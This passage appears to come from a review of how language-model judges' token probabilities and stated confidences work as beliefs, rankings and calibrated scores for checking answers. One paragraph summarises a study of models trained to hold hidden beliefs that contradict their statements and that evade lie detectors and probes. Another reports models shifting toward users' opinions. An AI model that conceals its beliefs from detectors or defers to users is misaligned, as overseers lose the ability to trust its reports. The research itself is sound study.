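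Requiring perfect coherence would be too strict, since people's beliefs aren't perfectly coherent. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found that at most 0.21% of the measured pairs of claims had exactly coherent probabilities, though most pairs needed only modest adjustments to become coherent. A departure from coherence of 0.03 is compatible with treating the score as a credence, but a departure of 0.29 makes it hard to say which of the two scores would be the credence.

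Passing the test is weak evidence of belief, however. A judge that gives 0.5 to every claim and every negation passes, and so does one that gives the probability that most people would accept the claim. Scores can also be adjusted so that they pass. If a judge gives 0.7 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation, the log-probability differences (d) are 0.85 and 0.41. Half the gap between them is 0.22, so the claim's new d is 0.22, a score of 0.55, and the negation's is −0.22, a score of 0.45. Scores adjusted this way always sum to 1, and they may be better measurements because any constant preference for "Yes" cancels out. But because the arithmetic guarantees the sum, it is no longer evidence of belief.

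### Rewording and swapped labels

A belief about an answer shouldn't depend on how the question is worded. Keeling and Street point out that "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" ask the same thing, yet models can give "Yes" a different probability after each. Anyone who treats one of these probabilities as the model's credence has to explain why that wording is the right one. Averaging over many wordings makes the choice less arbitrary, but someone still has to decide which ones to include.

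Swapping the labels can separate a judge's bias towards a label from its assessment of the answer. Suppose a judge's d would be 1.0 without any bias, but it has a bias of 0.5 towards the letter X. If X means "correct", its d is 1.5 and its score is 0.82. If X means "incorrect", its d is 0.5 and its score is 0.62. Averaging the two values of d gives 1.0, a score of 0.73. The same method works for the order of two options if the judge's bias towards the first one is constant. If the bias varies from answer to answer, some of it remains in the average.

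Irrelevant details in a prompt can also make a model's probabilities less coherent. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked models to forecast events constructed from stock returns. They measured incoherence as the largest profit someone could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. Irrelevant details in the context could increase that profit by an order of magnitude. A weak judge reading a long solution also encounters plenty of irrelevant detail, although judging a solution is a rather different task from forecasting these events.

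### Evidence and other choices

A credence should also change by the right amount when new evidence arrives. The difference d is the logarithm of the odds that the judge gives to "Yes" over "No", which makes the correct change easy to calculate:

new d = old d + log( P(evidence if the answer is correct) / P(evidence if it is incorrect) )

Suppose a judge's score is 0.70, so its d is 0.85. The judge is then told that the answer has passed a check that 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones pass. The ratio of these rates is 3, and its logarithm is 1.10, so d should rise to 1.95 and the score to 0.875. A remark that is equally likely whether the answer is correct or not has a ratio of 1 and should leave the score unchanged.

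Botas and colleagues tested the second half of this requirement on 18 models. They wrote prompts about 349 claims in which the user seemed to believe or doubt the claim but gave no new evidence. They then measured, in log-odds, how far the support expressed in the models' replies moved towards the user's view. In conversation, Claude Fable 5 barely moved, while GLM-5.2 moved 28% as far as the user. When the user assigned a task that took the claim for granted, the leading models moved between 17% and 70% as far. These figures come from written replies, not token scores, but a model that defers to a user's opinion may also defer to a proposer's confident tone. A later section covers how a judge's score responds to actual arguments.

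The remaining test is whether the score guides the judge's other choices. A judge that gives an answer 0.95 should use it in the next step of a calculation, and should choose it over an alternative that it scored 0.20. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a more direct version, in which researchers alter the activations that seem to represent a belief. If they reverse a model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry", the model should stop recommending an umbrella in the rain. As of 2024, other researchers had tried such changes on simple true-or-false questions, but no one had tested them comprehensively across different tasks.

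A model's statements can also conflict with its other choices. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) studied 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs that contradicted what they said. The hidden beliefs appeared in the models' written reasoning and carried over to new tasks. A lie detector based on log-probabilities worked on models that had only been told to lie, but it did much worse on these models, as did two probes. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what models believe. Nobody has a reason to train an ordinary weak judge this way, so its score may be a better guide to its beliefs, but the score alone can't rule out a difference between what the judge says and what it believes.

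### Accuracy and the judge's own opinion

These tests are needed even when the scores match the answer key, because many other properties coincide with truth on a typical dataset, including being widely believed and being easy to verify online. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes that classified scientific statements with 81% to 83% accuracy. On negated versions of such statements, similar probes were 37% to 41% accurate, which is worse than guessing. They had apparently learned something that coincided with truth only in the original sentences.

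The judge's own opinion is especially hard to separate from the truth, because the two usually agree. Suppose the judge is right about 900 of 1,000 answers. A signal that copies the judge's opinion perfectly is then 90% accurate. So is a signal that detects the truth with 10% random errors, unrelated to the judge's opinion. The two signals can be distinguished on the 100 answers that the judge gets wrong, where the first is always wrong and the second is still right about 90% of the time.

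*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) used such disagreements to test four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered mathematics questions and questions about film actors eight times. Lu kept questions with both correct and incorrect answers, picked one of each, and asked the model whether it believed each answer was correct. Lu computed this self-judgment the same way as a judge score and kept only pairs in which both scores were at most 0.3 or at least 0.7. The important cases were correct answers that the model rejected and wrong answers that it endorsed.

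Lu then built a probe from the average difference in activations between correct and incorrect answers, without using the model's self-judgments, and applied it to the other subject. A probe that tracked correctness would have ranked the correct answers that the model rejected above the wrong answers that it endorsed. In all eight comparisons, the probe ranked the wrong answers higher, with an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.87, so its rankings matched the model's self-judgments rather than the correctness labels it was trained on.

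Lu then separated the part of the activations associated with self-judgment from the part associated with correctness. The self-judgment part predicted the model's verdicts in the other subject with an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.93. The correctness part predicted actual correctness with an AUROC of only 0.17 to 0.44, so on these cases it tended to rank wrong answers above correct ones. On two multiple-choice datasets, Lu replaced "Yes" and "No" with X and Y and averaged over both assignments of the labels. The self-judgment part still did better in all 16 comparisons, though four were statistically inconclusive.

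This is a problem for reading the truth from a model's activations, but it gives the credence reading some support. Lu recorded the activations before asking for the verdict, so the later "Yes" or "No" wasn't just a product of that question. The signal also carried over between calculation and recall, the kind of uniformity Herrmann and Levinstein ask for. The signal could still reflect the model's commitment to an answer it had just given, or the answer's familiarity or fluency. A weak judge hasn't committed itself to a stronger model's answer, so the signal might be weaker or different when it judges one. Lu also selected confident verdicts, so the results don't show how common such disagreements are in ordinary use.

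A score can accurately measure a judge's belief even when the belief is false. Suppose a judge gives 0.86 to the claim that 14 × 14 is 197. If it also gives 0.14 to the negation, produces 197 when it does the multiplication itself, and uses 197 in later steps, then 0.86 may be a very good measure of its belief, even though the correct product is 196. Conversely, a judge that gives long answers high scores will look accurate on any dataset where long answers happen to be correct, even if it has no belief about whether they are correct.

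Herrmann and Levinstein apply the accuracy standard only to questions on which a model should have true beliefs. They compare this to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, where one starts with whether it is raining rather than with monetary policy. For a weak judge, easy questions can help show whether its scores express beliefs. Its errors on hard questions don't count against the scores expressing beliefs, but they matter to anyone who relies on the scores.

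### Token confidence in debates

Researchers sometimes also treat the probabilities of tokens other than a verdict as a sign of a model's confidence. *The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026) measured confidence from the log-probabilities of the tokens that two copies of GPT-4o-mini wrote while debating what grades to give school essays. One copy, the Constructor, argued for a range of grades, and the other, the Auditor, criticized the argument. GPT-5-mini then rated each side's reasoning for following instructions, justifying its claims and citing evidence, and flagged critical failures such as invented evidence.

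Confidence had an average rank correlation of 0.34 with the rated quality of the Constructor's reasoning and 0.18 with the Auditor's. It was better at detecting critical failures, with an AUROC of 0.80 for the Constructor and 0.63 for the Auditor. Keramati and colleagues suggest that supporting a position is more predictable than looking for flaws in one. If so, a critic's low token probabilities may partly reflect its role, and comparing the two debaters' confidence would disadvantage the critic.

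Even these modest figures are probably too high. Keramati and colleagues tried many measures of confidence, such as the average or the spread over different parts of a response, and reported the strongest result for each combination of role and quality rating, some of which will have been strongest by chance. GPT-5-mini assigned the ratings, so the correlations could also reflect a style that GPT-4o-mini writes fluently and GPT-5-mini rates highly. Keramati and colleagues proposed comparing confidence with the correctness of the final answer, including in mathematics and factual questions, but they reported results only for the rated quality of reasoning about essays, which don't show whether a confident debater is more likely to be right.

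## Scores as rankings: three open models judging mathematics answers

A judge score can be useful for ranking answers even if it doesn't express a belief. Gulati and Wunder tested how well it ranks mathematics answers using three open models: Gemma 3 12B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each model solved the test problems in GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems), then read each of its own solutions and judged whether it was correct. The researchers computed a judge score for each solution and compared the scores with the answer keys, leaving out solutions that ran out of space before reaching an answer. The models' error rates ranged from 6% for Gemma on GSM8K to 49% for Llama on MATH.

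Each model judged its own answers, so the results may not carry over to a judge weaker than the proposer. A model tends to miss its own mistakes. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) found that judges were biased towards accepting wrong solutions from themselves and from models in the same family. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six judges on questions about medical images, without telling them which model had written each answer. All six were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models. A separate weak judge might avoid some of these shared mistakes, but a stronger proposer's mistakes are also harder to spot. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that weaker models made more surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, which helped judges to reject their solutions. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of difficult mathematics,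 Claude Sonnet 4 was a relatively weak judge and failed to identify errors in stronger models' solutions. The three open models' AUROCs could therefore overestimate or underestimate how well a weak judge would score a stronger proposer's answers.

### Token matching and list length

Gulati and Wunder checked whether the way they extracted scores affected the results. A loose rule that counts any token starting with "no" as a "NO" verdict matches 765 tokens in Gemma's vocabulary, including "not" and "November". Matching only the exact verdict words changed the AUROC by at most 0.0011 across the six combinations of model and dataset, probably because a judge assigns almost no probability to words such as "November" when it is about to give its verdict.

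They also recomputed the scores as if an interface had returned only the 20 most likely tokens, scoring an answer 0.5 when both verdicts were missing. The AUROC changed by less than 0.0001. Both verdicts were missing for at most 7 of Gemma's 4,883 MATH answers, and never in four of the six combinations. The rule for missing verdicts therefore made no practical difference, but it could matter with lists of five tokens, since the researchers tested only lists of 20 and 40.

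A verdict can be among the top 20 tokens even when the judge is about to write something else. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) measured how often judges choosing between two responses start with something other than a verdict. Llama 3.1 8B did so on less than 3% of pairs, but three judges from the newer Qwen3 family did so on 12% to 49%. For 924 pairs on which a judge didn't start with a verdict, they took its choice from the first-token probabilities anyway. When they swapped the order of the responses, the choice flipped 89.7% of the time, so the judge mostly favored whichever response came first. When they let the judge finish writing before reading its verdict, the choice flipped only 47.5% of the time. Gulati and Wunder's reassuring results therefore may not apply to other judges, even ones from a related family.

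### Crowded scores that rank well

Most of the scores were saturated, with 68% to 96% of them within 0.02 of 0 or 1, depending on the model and dataset. Scores this close together can still rank answers, because a ranking depends only on their order, however small the gaps.

Suppose a judge gives five correct answers scores of 0.9999, 0.9998, 0.9995, 0.999 and 0.998, and two wrong answers scores of 0.996 and 0.984. If the judge prints its more likely token, it accepts every answer, so its verdicts have an AUROC of 0.5. Its scores have an AUROC of 1, because every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one. The differences are much clearer in the log-probability gap d, which ranges from 4.1 for the lowest score to 9.2 for the highest. Rounding the scores to two decimal places lowers the AUROC to 0.75, because 0.996 becomes 1.00, the same as all five correct answers.

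In the real data, the scores of correct and wrong answers overlapped, but the continuous score still ranked answers much better than a sampled "YES" or "NO".

| Judge and dataset | Answers | Wrong answers | Scores within 0.02 of 0 or 1 | AUROC of score | AUROC of sampled verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 1,319 | 6.1% | 96% | 0.848 | 0.703 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 1,319 | 8.1% | 96% | 0.873 | 0.582 |
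| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 1,307 | 17.8% | 75% | 0.697 | 0.545 |
| Gemma 3 12B, MATH | 4,883 | 18.4% | 95% | 0.822 | 0.602 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 4,949 | 27.0% | 89% | 0.848 | 0.614 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 4,466 | 49.4% | 68% | 0.696 | 0.522 |

A verdict has only two values, so its AUROC is the average of the share of correct answers that the judge accepts and the share of wrong answers that it rejects. Qwen's verdicts have an AUROC of 0.582 on GSM8K, which is what a judge would get if it accepted 98% of correct answers but rejected only 18% of wrong ones. Qwen's score has an AUROC of 0.873 because the model usually gave "YES" slightly less probability when the answer was wrong, even if it accepted the answer. Llama's scores were the least saturated of the three models' but ranked its answers worst, so saturation wasn't the main obstacle to ranking.

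Exact ties are a more serious problem for ranking than crowding. Qwen's 1,319 scores on GSM8K had only 137 distinct values, and the largest group of identical scores contained 58 answers. But when the researchers selected the lowest-scoring 5% of answers, at most two answers tied at the cutoff in any of the six combinations. They averaged over the ways to break each tie, so the order of the answers in a file couldn't affect the result.

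Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found a similar advantage for continuous scores. They compared the mean of a judge's distribution over verdicts or ratings with its most likely choice, and the mean agreed with human preferences between two responses more often in 92 of 120 comparisons. When Llama 3.1 8B rated each response from 1 to 9, its most likely ratings tied on 35% of the pairs in one benchmark, and the mean was 69% accurate on those pairs. Asking the judges for an explanation first narrowed their distributions. The accuracy of Llama's mean rating was 72.7% with the explanation and 79.3% without it. The response people prefer isn't always the correct one, but the results support using the whole distribution and suggest that reasoning first can make the score less useful.

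### Review budgets

Suppose someone has time to check only 5% of a model's answers before releasing them, and checks those with the lowest scores. Gulati and Wunder measure how well this works with error recall, the share of all wrong answers that get checked.

Qwen got 107 of its 1,319 GSM8K answers wrong. A 5% review budget covers 66 answers, and the 66 with the lowest scores included 33 wrong ones, so the error recall was 33/107, or 31%. A random 66 would have included about five wrong answers, and with a perfect ranking all 66 would have been wrong. The 1,253 unchecked answers still included 74 wrong ones, an error rate of 5.9%, compared with 8.1% for all 1,319.

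AUROC is closely related to error recall. A wrong answer gets checked once the budget reaches its place in the queue, which starts with the lowest score. The average recall over all budgets from 0 to 100% is therefore 1 minus the average position of the wrong answers, measured as a fraction of the queue. On average, half of the other wrong answers are ahead of a given wrong answer. So is a fraction 1 − AUROC of the correct answers, because AUROC is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. If w is the share of answers that are wrong, the average position is w/2 + (1 − w)(1 − AUROC), and subtracting this from 1 gives

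average recall = w/2 + (1 − w) × AUROC

For Qwen on GSM8K, this is 0.081/2 + 0.919 × 0.873 = 0.84. Using the score to choose which answers to check finds 84% of the errors on average over all budgets, but only 31% at a budget of 5%. AUROC gives budgets between 75% and 80% the same weight as budgets between 0% and 5%, although few people who can check three quarters of the answers need a ranking. A judge with a good AUROC can therefore still miss most of the errors when the budget is small.

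### Comparison with a probe

Gulati and Wunder also tested whether a probe could find more errors than the score. The probe uses the outputs of the judge's attention heads, which are parts of the network that gather information from earlier tokens. The researchers recorded each head's output at the end of the judge's prompt, where they also read the score, and kept the 32 heads that best separated correct from wrong answers on the training problems. They then trained five small neural networks on the outputs of those heads, using thousands of the model's own answers and the answer key, and averaged the networks' predictions.

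The next table compares the two methods. The counts follow from the published error rates and recalls. The last column is for a probe trained on the other dataset.

| Judge and dataset | Answers checked at 5% | Wrong answers found by score | Wrong answers found by probe | AUROC of score | AUROC of probe | AUROC of transferred probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 66 | 21 | 39 | 0.848 | 0.879 | 0.808 |
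| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 66 | 33 | 43 | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.819 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 65 | 28 | 53 | 0.697 | 0.813 | 0.757 |
| Gemma 3 12B, MATH | 244 | 179 | 228 | 0.822 | 0.914 | 0.808 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 247 | 209 | 227 | 0.848 | 0.888 | 0.763 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 223 | 177 | 223 | 0.696 | 0.865 | 0.595 |

The probe found more errors than the score did in all six combinations when the researchers trained and tested it on the same dataset. At a 5% budget, it raised error recall by between 1.3 percentage points (Qwen on MATH) and 22.5 (Gemma on GSM8K). The gains on MATH are small partly because the budget limits recall. Llama got 2,208 MATH answers wrong, so checking 223 answers could find at most 10.1% of the errors. The probe came close to this limit, since essentially every answer it selected was wrong.

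For Qwen on GSM8K, the probe found ten more errors than the score even though its AUROC was slightly lower, which shows that AUROC can hide a difference at a small budget. At the larger budget of 20%, the probe was no longer clearly better for Gemma or Qwen on GSM8K.

The comparison favors the probe because it learned from thousands of labeled answers, while the score needs none. Gulati and Wunder acknowledge that a fairer test would train a classifier on the score and other information from the text. They also trained a classifier on seven simple features of each solution, such as its length, its number of digits and the size of its final answer. On Llama's MATH answers, this classifier ranked answers better than Llama's own score did, with an AUROC of 0.780 compared with 0.696. For Gemma and Qwen, the score did better than the seven features on both datasets.

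The probe mostly lost its advantage when the researchers trained it on one dataset and tested it on the other. Its AUROC was lower than the plain score's in five of the six transfers, and higher only when they moved Llama's probe from MATH to GSM8K. The change of dataset may not fully explain this, because they also ran the models at lower numerical precision and allowed longer replies on MATH. The probe may also have learned to detect the model's belief about its answer rather than whether the answer was correct, as Lu found for similar probes. Someone with no labeled answers from the new task, as is common with weak judges, would usually have done better with the plain score.

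A ranking can also help decide which problems should get more computation. On GSM8K, solving every problem five more times and taking the most common answer raised Llama's accuracy from 82.5% to 89.5%. Doing this for a random 10% of problems would raise accuracy by about 0.7 points. Choosing the 10% with the lowest scores raised it by about 1.7 points, and using the probe to choose them raised it by 2.9. For Gemma, which had far fewer errors to fix, the score and the probe did equally well. Neither method predicts whether more attempts will help. A low score suggests that the current answer is wrong, but the model may get the problem wrong again. Retrying can also replace correct answers with wrong ones, which happened on 28 problems when Llama retried them all.

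### Other questions and the missing calibration

This kind of score may work better on mathematics than on some other subjects. Lu and colleagues found that judges improved accuracy more on mathematics and logic than on questions that depend on recalling facts. Checking a calculation can be easier than doing it, whereas checking a fact usually requires knowing it. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, computed the same kind of self-judgment score for Qwen2.5 7B on multiple-choice questions. The AUROC was 0.886 on difficult science questions but only 0.667 on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. For TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, the AUROC on TruthfulQA was 0.363 with the default prompt, so the score tended to rank wrong answers above correct ones. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.51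 to 0.61 for P(True) on questions about tables, which is close to guessing.

All three models are newer than GSM8K and MATH and may have seen the problems in training, which could also make their scores look better. When Gulati and Wunder changed the names and numbers in GSM8K problems, the AUROC of Qwen's score fell from 0.873 to 0.783. They had only 100 problem templates, so the 95% interval for the change is wide, from −0.21 to +0.02. The other two models' scores did about as well as before.

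Gulati and Wunder don't report any measure of calibration, since none of their tests depends on it. Their results therefore support using the score to rank answers, but not treating it as a probability. For Llama on MATH, the published figures show that the scores can't have been calibrated. If they had been, at most 2% of the answers scored 0.98 or higher would have been wrong, and at most 2% of those scored 0.02 or lower would have been correct. These two groups contain 68% of the answers.

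Now suppose that Llama ranked every wrong answer in the remaining 32% above every correct one. This would lower the AUROC most if the group were evenly split, with correct and wrong answers each making up 16% of the total. The misordered pairs would then be 0.16 × 0.16 / (0.506 × 0.494), or about 10% of all pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The 2% of exceptions at each end could add about 3% more. The AUROC would therefore be at least 0.87, but it was 0.696, so many of Llama's near-certain scores must have been wrong. Strict answer matching may explain a few of these cases, since it counts 0.5 as wrong when the key has 1/2. But Llama's scores of 0.98 and 0.02 clearly didn't mean 98% and 2% chances of being correct.

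## Scores as probabilities: log-probabilities against stated confidence

When a judge's token scores are badly calibrated, an alternative is to ask it to write a probability as text. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) compared stated probabilities with log-probability scores on 490 pairs of chatbot responses and found that the stated probabilities were closer to the observed frequencies.

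The judge read a user's question and two responses, A and B. For the log-probability score, it had to answer "A" or "B", and the score for A was the probability of "A" divided by the combined probability of "A" and "B". For the stated probability, it was told to reply with only a number between 0 and 1 for how likely A was to be better. Landesberg then sorted the pairs into five bins by score and checked how often A was better in each bin.

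| Score for A | Average log-probability score | A was better | Average stated probability | A was better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.03 | 31% | 0.17 | 12% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.31 | 57% | 0.29 | 41% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.50 | 38% | 0.43 | 53% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.69 | 36% | 0.69 | 46% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.98 | 61% | 0.88 | 76% |

The average gap between score and frequency is 0.27 for the log-probability scores and 0.12 for the stated probabilities. Both averages weight every bin equally. Most log-probability scores were below 0.2 or above 0.8, where the gaps are large, so weighting bins by the number of pairs they hold, as the ECE does, would probably increase the average gap for the log-probability scores.

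The stated probabilities weren't well calibrated either. When the judge stated a probability of about 0.69 that A was better, A was better only 46% of the time. Landesberg doesn't give the number of pairs in each bin. With 50 pairs in a bin, the standard error of a frequency near one half would be 0.07, so chance could explain some of the smaller gaps.

### The labels and the judge

The labels in this comparison seem to come from another model's ratings. Landesberg used quality scores from an existing dataset and counted response A as better if its score was higher. The prompts and chatbots match those in *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025), where GPT-5 rated every response from 0 to 100. If the scores are those ratings, the table shows how well the judge predicted which response GPT-5 would rate higher, rather than which response was correct or which one people preferred.

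It is also unclear which model was the judge. Landesberg names GPT-5 at a temperature of 0 as the judge in the main experiments and doesn't name a separate one for the 490 pairs. But Landesberg and Narayan reported that GPT-5 couldn't be run at a temperature of 0, and they used GPT-4.1 nano, a much cheaper model, as their judge. The base GPT-5 models also returned no log-probabilities when Domingues and colleagues requested them. So the log-probabilities probably came from another model. If it was GPT-4.1 nano, the comparison is between a weak judge and a stronger model's ratings.

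### Why the token probabilities were overconfident

Landesberg's explanation is that token probabilities reflect the judge's confidence after it has committed to an answer format, while asking for a probability makes it reason about its uncertainty.

A judge that answers "A" or "B" computes its token probabilities before it writes the letter, so it can express doubt by putting 0.6 on "A" and 0.4 on "B". But neither letter means "A is slightly better", so a judge that is always nearly certain of its next token can't express doubt this way. It can if it is asked for a number, because it can put nearly all its probability on the text "0.6".

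The second half has less support. The prompt told the judge to give no explanation, so it couldn't reason in writing. In a separate test on 300 prompts, Landesberg asked a judge to think step by step before rating responses. Its accuracy at picking the best response fell from 39% to 35%, although it wrote 287 tokens instead of 6. Asking for a 95% confidence interval with each rating didn't reduce accuracy, and wider intervals were weakly associated with worse mistakes (a correlation of 0.10). Asking about uncertainty may therefore help even without reasoning. However, the intervals were too narrow, since only 74% of them contained the label.

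Training can also make a model's token probabilities overconfident. Suppose A is better in 60% of the cases that look the same to a model. Pre-training minimizes log loss, which is lowest when the model gives "A" a probability of 0.6. If developers then train the model with a reward of 1 for each correct choice, answering "A" 60% of the time earns 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 on average, while always answering "A" earns 0.60. This reward therefore pushes the probability of "A" towards 1, even though the model has no new information about the responses.

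Early findings fit this account. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that large pre-trained models were well calibrated on suitably formatted multiple-choice questions, but that models trained on human feedback needed a temperature correction. Landesberg cites *Just Ask for Calibration*, a 2023 paper by Tian and colleagues on models trained with human feedback, as an earlier result in favor of stated probabilities.

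Newer work suggests that pre-trained models aren't reliably calibrated when they write numbers. In *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) had a pre-trained 4-billion-parameter Qwen model answer open-ended prompts and then predict how GPT-5.4 would rate each answer on five qualities, from 0 to 9. Its predictions were well above chance but often overconfident. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, it scored 0.50 to 0.70 on three benchmarks, and training on 160 examples raised this to 0.61 to 0.75. These figures measure agreement with GPT-5.4, not correctness, and they come from written ratings. Separating the effect of training from that of the answer format would require repeating Landesberg's comparison on a model before and after instruction tuning.

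### Other comparisons of the two scores

Stated probabilities also did better than first-token probabilities in Li and colleagues' coherence test of Qwen3.8-27B. But token probabilities did better for the fine-tuned debate judge in the next section.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, compared both methods on the same Qwen model. In one version the model wrote its probabilities as text, and in the other they normalized its first-token probabilities over "Yes" and "No", or over the labels of several options. Both versions chose actions in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it on a table. The version with written probabilities completed 49.3% of the tasks, and the other completed 45.0%. These percentages imply 69 and 63 successes on 140 tasks, with one attempt at each, so the difference could easily be due to chance.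 Success rates also depend only on which action the model prefers, so they don't test calibration.

For general chat models with uncorrected scores, the evidence is limited but mostly favors stated probabilities over log-probabilities. It doesn't show that log-probabilities contain less information, because correcting them might make them just as useful.

### Choosing among answers to one question

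Best-of-N selection, which means picking the best of several answers to one question, depends only on how the judge ranks those answers. Landesberg's main result is that a judge can look good across a whole dataset and still be bad at best-of-N selection.

Suppose two answers to an easy question have true quality scores of 0.9 and 0.8, and two answers to a hard question have 0.3 and 0.2. A judge gives the first pair 0.80 and 0.85, and the second pair 0.20 and 0.25. Across all four answers, its scores have a correlation of 0.97 with true quality. But the judge gives the worse answer a higher score on both questions, and the correlation is high only because it scores answers to the easy question above answers to the hard one.

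Landesberg tested this on 5,000 prompts with four responses each, all from Llama models with 70 or 405 billion parameters. The judge's ratings correlated at 0.47 with the labels overall, but only at 0.27 after subtracting each prompt's average. The judge picked the best response 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for a random choice.

Landesberg also measured recovery, the share of the possible improvement over random choice that the judge achieves. If random responses average 0.70 in quality, the best response has 0.90 and the judge's pick has 0.74, recovery is 0.04 / 0.20, or 20%. The judge in the main experiment had a recovery of 21%. In a smaller test on 40 prompts, a judge identified as GPT-5 had a recovery of 80%, which is another reason to doubt that GPT-5 was the judge in the main experiment.

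The overall correlation was misleading because 81% of the variation in the labels was between prompts, not between responses to the same prompt. Ties made the choice even harder, because the judge used only about 20 different ratings and gave equal ratings to 67% of the pairs of responses to the same prompt. In a sample of 500 prompts, at least two responses shared the top rating 99% of the time. Averaging five ratings of each response reduced this to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, so ties weren't the main problem. Log-probability scores would also break most ties, but Landesberg didn't test this.

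Direct comparisons gave mixed results. On 7,000 pairs, asking the judge which response was better raised recovery from 21% to 61%, partly because it rarely declared a tie. But when judges compared every pair among four responses instead of rating each response separately, recovery fell from 26% to 12% for GPT-4.1 mini and from 80% to 69% for GPT-5.

The issue also occurs when the labels record correctness. On 512 mathematics problems with 32 answers each, the correlation was 0.38 overall and 0.30 within problems, and recovery was 30%. Gulati and Wunder scored one answer per problem, so a judge could get a good AUROC in their tests partly by recognizing hard problems, which wouldn't help it choose among several answers to the same problem.

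The wording of the question can cause a similar failure. Liu and colleagues had six models, including both versions of Qwen, score each action in finished ALFWorld episodes. When asked whether the task would succeed, the models gave similar scores to actions in the same episode, because those actions all led to the same outcome. Jev, the commercial model from Li and colleagues' coherence test, scored actions that completed a subgoal only 0.05 higher than actions that changed nothing. The gap was 0.36 when the question was whether the action had helped. All six models separated the two kinds of action better with the second question.

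Asking Jev whether each action had helped also produced a better reward than asking whether the task would succeed. Liu and colleagues used Jev's scores to help train a policy with 1.5 billion parameters, which completed 82.9% of the tasks with the first question and 69.3% with the second. Training on success or failure alone gave 72.8%, a figure they took from another paper. Jev completed only 42.9% of the tasks itself, so a model that is bad at a task can still judge it usefully. But Jev had the advantage of seeing each whole episode before scoring any action, while judges of written answers don't usually see the consequences of those answers.

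### Rescaling the scores

Temperature scaling divides d, the difference between the two log-probabilities, by a constant called the temperature. A score of 0.98 corresponds to a d of 3.89. At a temperature of 3, d becomes 1.30 and the score falls to 0.79. A score of 0.90 becomes 0.68, and one of 0.60 becomes 0.53. The scores keep their order, and each stays on the same side of 0.5. Researchers choose the temperature by trying different values on labeled answers and keeping the one with the lowest average log score penalty.

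A single temperature can't correct Landesberg's log-probability scores. It would take a temperature of about 8.7 to reduce the highest bin's average from 0.98 to the observed 0.61, but only 4.3 to raise the lowest bin's from 0.03 to 0.31. Platt scaling can match both because it also adds a constant:

new d = a × d + b

Setting a to 0.17 and b to −0.21 gives the right frequencies for these two bins and reduces the average gap across all five from 0.27 to 0.07. The average gap for stated probabilities is 0.12, but the comparison is unfair because the correction is tested on the same data it uses, and the stated probabilities could be rescaled too. Much of the difference in calibration may therefore be easy to remove.

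Rescaling can't make the scores more informative. After rescaling, the average score is 0.61 in the highest bin and 0.31 in the lowest. For the stated probabilities, the observed frequencies in these bins were 76% and 12%. If enough pairs fall in the outer bins, the stated probabilities also better separate the pairs where A is better from those where B is.

Rescaling also cannot fix best-of-N selection, because the answer with the highest score still ranks first afterward. Landesberg applied isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never decreases, to the ratings of five judges. The ratings' overall correlation with the labels rose by 23% on average, but recovery fell by 0.3 percentage points. Letting the correction also depend on response length raised recovery by 2.6 points by breaking ties, but made the judges' preferences between responses less accurate.

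Correcting for prompt bias doesn't require labels. The method is to replace the question and answer with a placeholder such as "N/A", measure its d, and subtract that value from the d of every real answer. If the placeholder has a d of 0.80, an answer with a d of 1.68 drops to 0.88, and its score drops from 0.84 to 0.71. This assumes that an unbiased judge would give the placeholder a d of 0 and that the bias is the same for real answers. Subtracting removes a constant bias toward "Yes" but doesn't fix overconfidence.

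### The labels that a weak judge saves

Fitting a temperature or the two parameters of Platt scaling requires some labeled answers, and checking the resulting probabilities requires more. If 80 of the 100 labeled answers in a bin are correct, the observed frequency of 0.80 has a standard error of 0.04, so checking five bins with similar precision requires about 500 labels.

Labels are easy to produce when reference answers exist. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) had a large model compare answers with reference answers, and its verdicts matched human labels 97.5% of the time. They trained small judges on about a million of these verdicts, which raised a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy in judging competition mathematics answers from 58.7% to 90.5%. But these judges are also shown the reference answer with each answer they judge. Without reference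 answers, an expert may have to produce each label.

One might hope that a few labels and many cheap verdicts could replace a large number of labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved that a weak judge can't save much in this way. They considered the task of estimating how often a model is correct. One can average the judge's verdicts over many unlabeled answers, counting an acceptance as 1 and a rejection as 0, and use a few labels to correct the judge's bias:

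estimate = average verdict on unlabeled answers + average of (label − verdict) on labeled answers

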